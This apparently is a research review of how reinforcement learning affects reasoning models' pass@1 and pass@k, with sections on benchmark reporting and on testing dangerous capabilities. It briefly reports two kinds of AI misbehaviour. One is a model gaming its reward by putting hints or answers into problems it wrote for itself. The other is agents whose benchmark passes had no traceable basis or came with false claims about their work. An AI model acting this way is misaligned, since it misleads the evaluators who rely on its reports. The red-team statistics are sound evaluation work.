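A drop in variety causes a loss only when the answers that disappear include the only correct ones. Yang's SFT model also gave fewer different answers than its base model, but never fell behind.

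In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured how a model's ability to carry out its strategies changes during training. Liu's theory treats this ability as fixed. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could group solutions by their first number and operation and check which groups a model had stopped using.

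When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with PPO, its pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5% between steps 50 and 275, while its pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The share of all possible solutions that appeared in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. The comparison starts at step 50 because the base model rarely produced answers in a valid format, and its pass@256 was 22.8%.

The final model rarely started some groups of solutions. It completed a solution from these groups in 1.8% of attempts on its own and in 21.2% when the prompt supplied the first number and operation. Some increase is inevitable because the hint removes the need to choose that opening, but early in training the success rate with such a hint was only 11.3%. The model got better at finishing these solutions while it largely stopped starting them, so the ability to carry out a method can change during training.

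By contrast, ProRL rarely solved its locked problems even when given a long correct opening. A Countdown solution takes a few operations, and its opening settles much of the puzzle, while a competition solution can go wrong at many later points. A changed preference between opening moves therefore cannot fully explain ProRL's failures on the locked problems. Training may also have weakened later steps, although Yang does not report the same test on the base model.

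## Training meant to keep or raise success over many attempts

Losses at large k (many attempts per problem) may be inherent to reinforcement learning or may come from the way developers usually run it. The second explanation seems more likely in theory, because the exact optimum for right-or-wrong rewards has no such loss. Some researchers report training methods that even raise the ceiling. Others change one part of the usual training method and measure how much of the loss disappears.

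### Longer training

The best-known claim of a higher ceiling comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which researchers at NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO for much longer than usual. The training problems covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A KL penalty kept the model close to a reference model, which the researchers periodically replaced with a recent copy of the model in training so that the penalty didn't stop further progress. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks on which the starting model had failed at every attempt.

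Wu and colleagues' counts and Yang's re-test both confirm gains of this kind, but in both, ProRL lost more problems than it gained.

ProRL combines long training with varied tasks and resets of the reference model, so its results don't isolate the effect of length. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, tested length separately as a control for their own method. They extended an ordinary RLVR run on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and average pass@1 on six competition benchmarks rose by 2.1 points and pass@32 by 1.7. But pass@256 fell as GRPO continued in Yue and colleagues' runs on 2,000 problems. The studies used different models and values of k, but the contrast would fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that repeated training on already solved problems causes much of the decline.

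### Curriculum RL

GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supply the missing signal with a few worked solutions. Their recipe has three steps, which they repeat three times:

1. Sample the current model up to 256 times on each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
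2. Pick 20 to 43 problems near the model's limit, some barely solved and some unsolved. A stronger teacher model writes a structured solution to each, and SFT trains the model on them.
3. Run GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. These are the averages over all fifteen pairs of model and benchmark, in percent:

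| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.0 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 12.8 | 48.5 |
| Curriculum RL | 17.5 | 58.8 |

The paper's pass@1 figures are rough. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 after curriculum RL, one table lists 63.9% and another lists 46.1%, both far above the base model's 17.7%.

With 256 attempts, the five base models left a total of 538 problems unsolved, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The curriculum models left 350 unsolved, so they must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Wu and colleagues found that losses exceeded gains in every model they examined.

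One of the five counts, the one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, looks wrong. It lists 86 problems as unsolved before training, but the model's benchmark scores imply only 53. The other four models together still gained 173 problems and lost 33.

Some base models also scored suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and 17% within 256 attempts. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports 43% on a single attempt for an older and slightly smaller reasoning model from the same company. Many of the base model's answers in the curriculum study probably ran out of tokens or failed a format check. If so, the trained model solved some of the new problems because it finished its answers properly, not because it was better at mathematics.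 Cai and colleagues do not state their token limit.

Their comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, because it includes no model that received only the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can raise the ceiling. But the teacher wrote very few solutions here, so GRPO may well have produced much of the gain.

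### What ordinary GRPO forgets and learns

Even without a teacher, GRPO solves some problems that its base model never did. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared it with the base model on five benchmarks, with up to 256 attempts per problem. Each figure is a percentage of problems, averaged over the benchmarks:

| | GRPO | Flat-GRPO |
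|---|---|---|
| Solved before and after training | 57.7 | 61.2 |
| Solved only before (forgotten) | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Solved only after (new) | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Never solved | 30.6 | 29.7 |

GRPO had a net loss of 0.9 points, but results changed on almost 12% of problems. The net loss is small, since a single problem in any of the three 30-problem benchmarks moves the average by two-thirds of a point.

Kim and colleagues propose Flat-GRPO, which uses sharpness-aware minimization on some training steps. This technique first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the training loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This favours weights that still work after small changes. In the researchers' analysis, it also slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct answers.

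Flat-GRPO had a modest effect on mathematics. Over three training runs, GRPO averaged 15.6% at pass@1 and 64.8% at pass@256, while Flat-GRPO averaged 15.2% and 67.3%. The 95% intervals around the pass@256 figures extend three to four points on each side, which is more than the 2.5-point gain. However, pass@256 also rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points in all five of the other comparisons with small models and related algorithms.

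A test on short Python programs gave a clearer result. The base model solved 42.3% in one attempt and 91.5% in 256. The model trained with GRPO solved 56.7% and 85.6%, and the one trained with Flat-GRPO solved 54.5% and 89.6%. Flat-GRPO kept most of GRPO's gain on a single attempt. At 256 attempts, it recovered about two-thirds of GRPO's loss but still scored below the base model.

### Rewarding groups of answers

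If evaluators will count success over k attempts, developers can train for that directly. Chen, Qin and colleagues do this by treating every possible set of k sampled answers as one unit, which earns a reward of 1 if any answer in it is correct. Suppose the model samples N answers to a problem and W of them are wrong. The average reward over all sets is the unbiased estimate of pass@k:

R = 1 − C(W, k)/C(N, k)

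With σ = √(R(1 − R)), each answer's advantage is the average over the sets that contain it:

correct answer: (1 − R)/σ

wrong answer: [1 − R − C(W − 1, k − 1)/C(N − 1, k − 1)]/σ

With eight answers, two of them correct, and k = 4, there are 70 possible sets of four. Fifteen contain only wrong answers, so R is 0.79 and σ is 0.41. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.21/0.41, or +0.52. A wrong answer belongs to 35 sets, 10 of which have no correct answer, so it gets (0.21 − 0.29)/0.41, or −0.17. The table compares these advantages with ordinary GRPO's for several groups of eight.

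| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO: correct / wrong | Pass@4 training: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 |

Once five of the eight answers are correct, every set of four contains a success, and the problem stops affecting the weights. Pass@k training therefore concentrates its updates on problems that the model seldom solves. It also penalises wrong answers less, so it does little to discourage an unusual approach that fails.

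Chen and colleagues trained with 32 answers per problem. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@k, in percent. For the last column, they used ordinary RLVR after pass@k training.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary RLVR | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, puzzles | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, puzzles | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
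| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 24.6 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 | 31.4 / 58.6 |

Pass@k training beat ordinary RLVR on pass@k in all three rows, and its pass@1 was at most 0.7 points lower. The two-stage recipe had the highest pass@1, although part of that may come from the extra training. The jump in the first row also depends heavily on one kind of puzzle, cryptography, where pass@1 rose from 14% after pass@k training to 97% after the second stage.

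These scores come from only eight answers per question, so they show better results over a few attempts but are weak evidence about the ceiling. The test on text mazes used 32 answers per maze. After ordinary RLVR, a 7B model solved 13.9% of mazes in one attempt and 14.4% in several, so it solved some mazes nearly every time and the rest almost never. After pass@k training, it solved 47.7% in one attempt and 65.0% in several.

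### Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

On any single problem, raising pass@k and raising pass@1 both mean raising p, so the two goals cannot conflict. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that they can still conflict across problems. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k is:

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

The gradient of pass@k is therefore the gradient of pass@1 with each problem's term multiplied by this weight. For k = 8, the weight is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.0001 for one it solves 80% of the time.

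Suppose 80% of problems are easy and 20% are hard. A small change to the weights raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by one point on every easy problem but lowers it by two points on every hard one. Average p rises by 0.4 points, so pass@1 training makes the change. Pass@8 training makes the opposite change because it gives the easy problems little weight, so pass@8 rises and pass@1 falls. Barakat and colleagues call this kind of spillover between problems prompt interference. The conflict would not occur if changes that raised average p did not lower p on any hard problem.

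To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on a pass@8 objective five times and evaluated it on 500 held-out problems. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. Both changes are several times larger than their 95% margins of about half a point. The cosine between the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, fell from +0.03 to −0.25 during training.

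Chen and colleagues saw almost no such decline, perhaps because of the starting scores. When a model fails nearly every problem, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on the puzzles, all the weights are close to k, so pass@k training pushes the model in nearly the same direction as pass@1 training. The model in Barakat and colleagues' experiment already solved 70% of the problems, so the weights varied greatly. Developers could check for interference before choosing k, since the theory predicts that a larger k worsens it when updates from hard problems oppose the average update.

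Other ways of changing the reward, such as dividing it by the outcome's frequency as Sinha and colleagues do, spread probability among correct answers instead of focusing training on hard problems.

### Penalising the loss of old answers

An ordinary KL penalty is computed on the current model's answers, so it has little effect on solutions that the model has stopped producing. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compute the penalty on the starting model's answers instead. Before training, they sample eight of that model's answers to each problem. If at least six are right (seven for Qwen models), the problem goes into a set on which training should preserve performance. On these problems, the penalty discourages the model from giving low probability to a stored correct answer, while on all the others the model learns from reward alone.

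The experiments used forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to write SQL database queries from the Bird dataset. Spider is another SQL dataset, which the model did not train on. The "one answer" columns use the model's most likely answer, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
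|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon, all problems | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

Every penalty recovered at least part of what GRPO had lost on Bird. Only the last version, which preserved answers to all the problems, ended above the starting model at 16 attempts, but it scored lowest of the trained models on a single answer.

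Li and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the ordinary KL penalty. On Bird, though, forward and ordinary KL gave almost identical results. Forward KL did better on unfamiliar tasks, leading by five points at pass@16 on Spider. On mathematics problems, the SQL-trained models' average success over 8 to 64 attempts was 61.0% with forward KL and 48.5% with ordinary KL, compared with 60.4% before training.

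Something other than the direction of the KL divergence may explain this. Minimising forward KL on stored correct answers amounts to SFT on them, so training keeps reinforcing what the model could already do. Forward KL alone also does not guarantee coverage at the optimum, according to GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis. Zhou's per-problem anchoring, which protects the hardest problems instead of the easiest, also raised pass@k.

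Results on mathematics depended on the model. Over seven benchmarks and 8 to 64 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 65.4% before training, 67.7% after GRPO and 70.7% with the Jensen–Shannon penalty. The corresponding averages for Llama 3.1 8B were 55.1%, 51.8% and 54.2%. GRPO raised Llama's single-attempt average by less than a point but lowered its average over 8 to 64 attempts by 3.3 points.

### Generating new problems

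A model that keeps practising on the same problems can earn rewards by repeating memorised solutions. Liang and colleagues have the model write new problems as it trains. When the model solves a hard problem, it uses its correct solution to write a different problem that the solution would also fit. The new problem should have the same answer as the original, so nobody has to label it. The model then tries to solve the new problem.

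At first, the researchers rewarded the model for writing any new problem that it could solve at least once. It learned to put hints, or even the answer, into the problem text. They then rewarded only problems that it solved in some attempts but not all.

The main test used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and six competition benchmarks. Three of the runs below are controls: ordinary RLVR, a longer run of ordinary RLVR, and a run with extra attempts at hard problems but no newly written problems.

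| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5 | 44.6 |
| Ordinary RLVR, extended | 24.6 | 46.3 |
| Extra attempts at hard problems | 21.7 | 50.9 |
| Self-written problems | 27.9 | 53.1 |

Extra attempts at hard problems produced most of the gain in pass@32 over ordinary RLVR, but slightly lowered pass@1. The new problems raised pass@32 a little further and pass@1 by about six points, so they mainly made single attempts more reliable.

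Training the model on its own problems raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 to 65.2%, from 42.4% with ordinary RLVR, but slightly lowered it on both halves of OlymMATH, another olympiad-level set. The researchers chose which checkpoints to report by their AIME scores, which biases the AIME results upward. They also tested the models with up to 1,024 attempts. On MATH-500, the starting model overtook the ordinary RLVR model with many attempts, but did not overtake the model trained on its own problems. On the AIME sets, both trained models stayed ahead of the starting model throughout.

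Training on self-written problems can also narrow the range of problems a model handles well. The original training problems and their variations all had whole-number answers. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, where answers take many forms, was 75.6%, compared with 87.0% for ordinary RLVR. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answers raised it to 88.6%.

### Averaging weights and choosing different pairs

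Developers can also recover some variety after training by averaging the weights of an early checkpoint with those of the last one. Dang and colleagues tested this mainly with SFT, where pass@1 kept rising during training while pass@k fell quickly. The averaged model recovered nearly all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint. Raising the sampling temperature could not match this combination. SFT can evidently lower pass@k too if it goes on long enough, so the SFT models that kept their range in Wu and colleagues' and Yang's experiments don't show that SFT always preserves it.

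*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), or DivPO, changes how preference fine-tuning pairs answers. The usual method samples several answers to a prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead pairs the most unusual good answer, as the preferred one, with the most typical poor answer, as the rejected one. Each update favours both quality and rarity, which should counteract any preference for familiar text in the original ratings. In tests on inventing characters and writing stories, DivPO increased variety at similar quality. These tasks have no verifier, so the results don't include pass@1 or pass@k. Verbalized sampling also increases variety on such tasks, without training.

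### What AI-produced proofs add

All of these experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs are short. Frontier systems, meanwhile, have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two standard assumptions, one about how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other about how fast it can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

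A proof like this shows what a whole frontier system can do, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the system's success also depends on its pretraining, its tools and the number of attempts it makes. Nobody tested the base model (the same model before reinforcement learning) with the same tools and number of attempts.

The proof is still relevant to how far results from short problems carry over, because small gains in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and any wrong step makes the attempt fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Training that made each step more consistent could therefore let the model complete a proof that the base model almost never would, even if it taught the model no new kind of step.

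## What a reported capability score should say

Developers usually report a benchmark result as one percentage. The same model can score very differently on the same problems, depending on how many answers it gives to each and how the evaluator chooses among them.

### Four scores from one model

Besides pass@1 and pass@k, developers can report majority-vote or best-of-n scores. In a majority vote, the model answers each problem n times and the evaluator submits the most frequent final answer. In best of n, a scorer such as a reward model picks one of the n answers. Pass@k is the best-of-k score when the scorer is a perfect checker.

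Suppose a benchmark has three problems and the model answers each nine times. On problem A it is right 90% of the time. On B it is right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. On C it is right 30% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. The scorer accepts every correct answer and one in five wrong ones, then picks one of the accepted answers at random.

| Problem | One attempt | Vote of nine | Best of nine, imperfect scorer | pass@9 |
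|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Voting works on B even though the model is usually wrong there, because two matching correct answers are enough to win. On C it does worse than a single attempt because the common mistake wins the vote about 90% of the time, even though at least one of the nine answers is correct 96% of the time. More attempts would not help much. With unlimited attempts, the vote settles at 0.67 and this scorer stays at 0.81, while pass@k approaches 1. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it does not suit proofs or long programs.

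Now suppose training makes the model always give its most common answer. It then solves A and B every time and C never, and all four scores are 0.67. That is 14 points above the original model's single-attempt score, equal to its vote score, and 31 points below its pass@9. All three comparisons are correct, but a headline that mixes two kinds of score can make the same training look like a success or a failure.

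### How Anthropic and OpenAI sample their scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 normally reports the average of five trials, run with default sampling settings, the highest effort level (which controls how much the model reasons), and context windows of up to a million tokens. Some tests differ, such as a physics benchmark with 16 attempts per problem. These scores are averages of single attempts, not the results of votes.

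In the tables of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released the same month, each score is the highest at any effort level. The tables do not give the number of attempts or a token budget. Both companies report Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line:

| Model | Score | Trials per task | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 10 | Anthropic |
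| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | Not given | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 5 | Public leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 15 | Anthropic |

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, yet their scores are five points apart, more than twice the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's table combines Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 with the leaderboard's figure for Fable 5, so Fable 5.1 appears to improve on Fable 5 by 11.3 points, while Anthropic measured an improvement of 13.8.

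Anthropic puts the standard error of its Terminal-Bench scores at 1.6 to 2 points, which matches the formula for independent attempts. For Fable 5.1, with 990 attempts, √(0.558 × 0.442/990) is 0.016. That formula ignores the grouping of attempts by task, so it probably understates the uncertainty about how a model would score on other tasks, as it did in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks and a similar number of attempts, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. It explains that on two-thirds of those tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Even with the smaller standard error, the 2.1-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could easily be noise.

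Reporting the best effort level adds a bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly lucky. If five effort levels were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest would be 2.3 points too high on average. Anthropic makes a similar choice on FrontierCode, a test of code changes, where it reports Fable 5.1 at medium effort. At higher effort the model made more edits outside the requested task, which the grader counts as failures. An instruction to be brief reduced those edits, but Anthropic reports the score without it, 63.6%. OpenAI reports 64.5% for GPT-6 Astra with an instruction to avoid unrelated changes, so the two scores, 0.9 points apart, were measured under different instructions.

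OpenAI reports both one-attempt and four-attempt scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so its failures must be concentrated on tasks that it rarely or never solves.

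With newer releases, the set of tasks can also change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. But Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model took over, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If a benchmark had 100 tasks and nine were left out, a model that solved 50 of the remaining 91 would score 55%. Its score would be 50% if the nine counted as failures and 59% if they counted as successes.

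Outside evaluators can apply one procedure to every company's models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores 60 at its top effort setting. Scores can still differ between versions of an index. OpenAI's September table gives GPT-6 Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of this index, while Artificial Analysis scored it at about 57 in November, presumably after revising the tests.

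### Five runs of the same agent

An average over five trials can still hide which tasks an agent solves reliably. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. It passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 every time:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| pass@5 | 27.6% |
| pass@1 | 19.3% |
| pass^5 | 13.8% |

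If every task had the same 19.3% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 66% and pass^5 close to zero. Most of the variation was between tasks, and the score on a typical task hardly changed from run to run.

Sediqin and colleagues also ran five models five times each on 50 of these tasks. They called a task unstable if its results did not all fall into the same band (pass, partial credit or fail). Between 18% and 46% of tasks were unstable, depending on the model. When a model had passed an unstable task in the original benchmark run, its repeat runs averaged 0.12 to 0.31 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Original failures tended to score higher when repeated, and the two effects nearly cancelled over all tasks. So the average from one run is roughly fair, but a list of tasks the model "can do" based on that run includes lucky passes.

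The stability figures are uncertain. Sonnet was unstable on 25% of tasks in the round of 87 and on 46% in the round of 50, although the 50 tasks came from the original 87 and the settings were the same. Sediqin and colleagues conclude that five runs give only a sample of an agent's stability. The gap is large enough that something else may also have differed between the two rounds.

An answer can also pass without any traceable source. The researchers tried to trace the values in each answer to program output or to material the agent had read. They found no traceable computation behind 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 original passes, compared with 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22. They then applied four conditions to 84 original passes: the benchmark's grader had to confirm the pass, the answer had to be traceable, the agent must not have made a serious false claim about its work, and the five repeat runs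 had to agree. Only 19 passes met all four. That count depends partly on another model's judgement, but only 34 passes met the grader and repeat-run conditions, which rely on that judgement much less.

### Estimating pass@k from few samples

Running thousands of attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict pass@k at large k from fewer attempts. A common method plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extends a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often fails. The points come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. A straight line may also fit only at values of k beyond the measured range. In the paper's tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

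Their alternative models the success probabilities of the problems themselves. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The method picks the values that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. Then, with B for the beta function:

predicted pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

With a = 1 and b = 9, pass@1 is 10% and pass@100 is 92%. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, pass@1 is still 10%, but pass@100 is only 41%, because far more problems are nearly impossible.

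Attempts at easy problems provide little information about how many others are nearly impossible. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. They tested the whole method on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, checking its estimates against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Its estimates were more accurate than those of the older methods across models and datasets. On the real data, they could not separate the benefit of choosing hard problems from that of the beta model. In simulations, choosing hard problems helped most when a few problems were much harder than the rest.

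The beta model assumes that every problem has some chance of success, so its predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. That assumption is wrong for a model that has effectively lost the ability to solve some problems. Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting beta distribution may differ from a benchmark's true distribution. The method is therefore better suited to rough forecasts than to deciding whether training lowered pass@k by one or two points. Yang's predictions from 256 attempts also failed to detect differences that small.

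*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts p, how often a model would answer a question correctly, before the model answers it. The prediction comes from a linear probe, a simple formula trained to estimate p from the model's internal activations. Putting the estimate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a predicted pass@k for each new question without repeated sampling.

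For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the probe's typical (root-mean-square) error for pass@64 on a single question was 0.12, against 0.39 when the verdict on one sampled answer was used as the estimate of p. A single verdict does badly because one failure gives a predicted pass@64 of zero, even if the model solves the question 30% of the time. For pass@1, the errors were almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.23. The probe can help decide how many attempts to allow for a question, but errors of this size are too large for detecting a small loss at high k unless they cancel across questions.

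### What a claim of improvement should include

A claim that training improved a model needs at least five pieces of information:

1. **The curve over k.** Pass@1 and pass@k at several larger values show whether a gain in reliability came with a loss of range. If a vote or a scorer chose the answers, both models need the same number of answers and the same rule.
2. **The starting model.** Anthropic and OpenAI compare new releases mainly with earlier releases and competitors. Such a comparison combines changes in pretraining, further training and tools. To isolate the effect of further training, evaluators have to test the same model before and after it.
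3. **The token limit.** Limits on tokens or steps can change a result, so the claim should also give the share of answers that each model failed to finish. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on a test of new software vulnerabilities, but notes that it reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.
4. **The number of problems.** On ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level questions, Anthropic reports 91.33% for Mythos 5.1 without tools and 93.88% with them. With four runs per question, that difference is five answers out of 196. The claim should also list any tasks that the evaluators left out.
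5. **The uncertainty.** An error bar should cover the difference between the two models on the same problems, and the claim should specify whether it reflects repeated attempts, the choice of problems or both. If developers want to credit the training method, and not just one trained model, they also need repeated training runs.

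## What this means for testing dangerous capabilities

Developers and government institutes test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The number of attempts a test should allow depends on who might misuse the model and how. Pass@k matters most for someone who can easily check each result, because they need only one success in many attempts, while pass@1 matters most for someone who has to trust a single answer. RLVR tends to raise pass@1 and sometimes lowers pass@k at large k, so it could make a model more useful to a novice who trusts the first answer and slightly less useful to an expert who can check hundreds of answers.

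### When one success is enough

If a model breaks into a test network in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The attacker can easily tell when an attempt has worked, and failures use only computing time as long as nobody notices them, as when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on a private machine. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, think well-resourced actors may be able to make hundreds of attempts in such settings, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on live systems.

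The risk of detection makes single-attempt reliability important even when success is easy to check. Suppose defenders notice 10% of failed attempts and shut the attacker out as soon as they notice one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and nothing else limits the number of attempts, the attacker's chance of getting in before being shut out is p/(p + 0.1(1 − p)). That is 17% for p = 2% and 91% for p = 50%. Raising p from 2% to 50% would therefore help this attacker far more than one who can make 100 attempts in private, and who already has an 87% chance of at least one success at p = 2%.

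In biology, a user often has no quick way to check advice. If a model's advice is correct 30% of the time, at least one of ten answers will be correct 97% of the time. But a novice who picks one at random is still right only 30% of the time, and testing each answer in a laboratory takes skill, materials and time. A majority vote helps only when the correct answer is the most common. An expert who can spot flawed answers benefits more from repeated sampling than a novice does.

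*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two trials that show the gap between advice and results. In one, nonexperts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on completing the several stages of the work. The laboratory trial is weak evidence about current models because it used models from mid-2025 and was small enough that it could miss a moderate effect.

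### What zero successes can rule out

After n straight failures, the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate p is roughly 3/n. The exact figure, which differs noticeably when n is small, is:

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failures, the bound is 26%. If an attacker then makes m attempts with the same model, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.05^(m/n):

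| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound, one attempt | Upper bound, 10 attempts | Upper bound, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Matching the attacker's number of attempts is therefore not enough, because the upper bound on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is still 95%. A tester needs about 28 times as many failed attempts as the attacker would make to lower that bound to 10%. These percentages are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero.

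The bounds also apply only to the setup the tester used. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. If it had failed a thousand times out of a thousand under the original settings, the resulting 0.3% bound on its success rate would not have applied to the new settings.

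Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a null result, meaning a test that finds no harmful output, should change anyone's beliefs. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that a model produces harmful output at rate p, or at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a null result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

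likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

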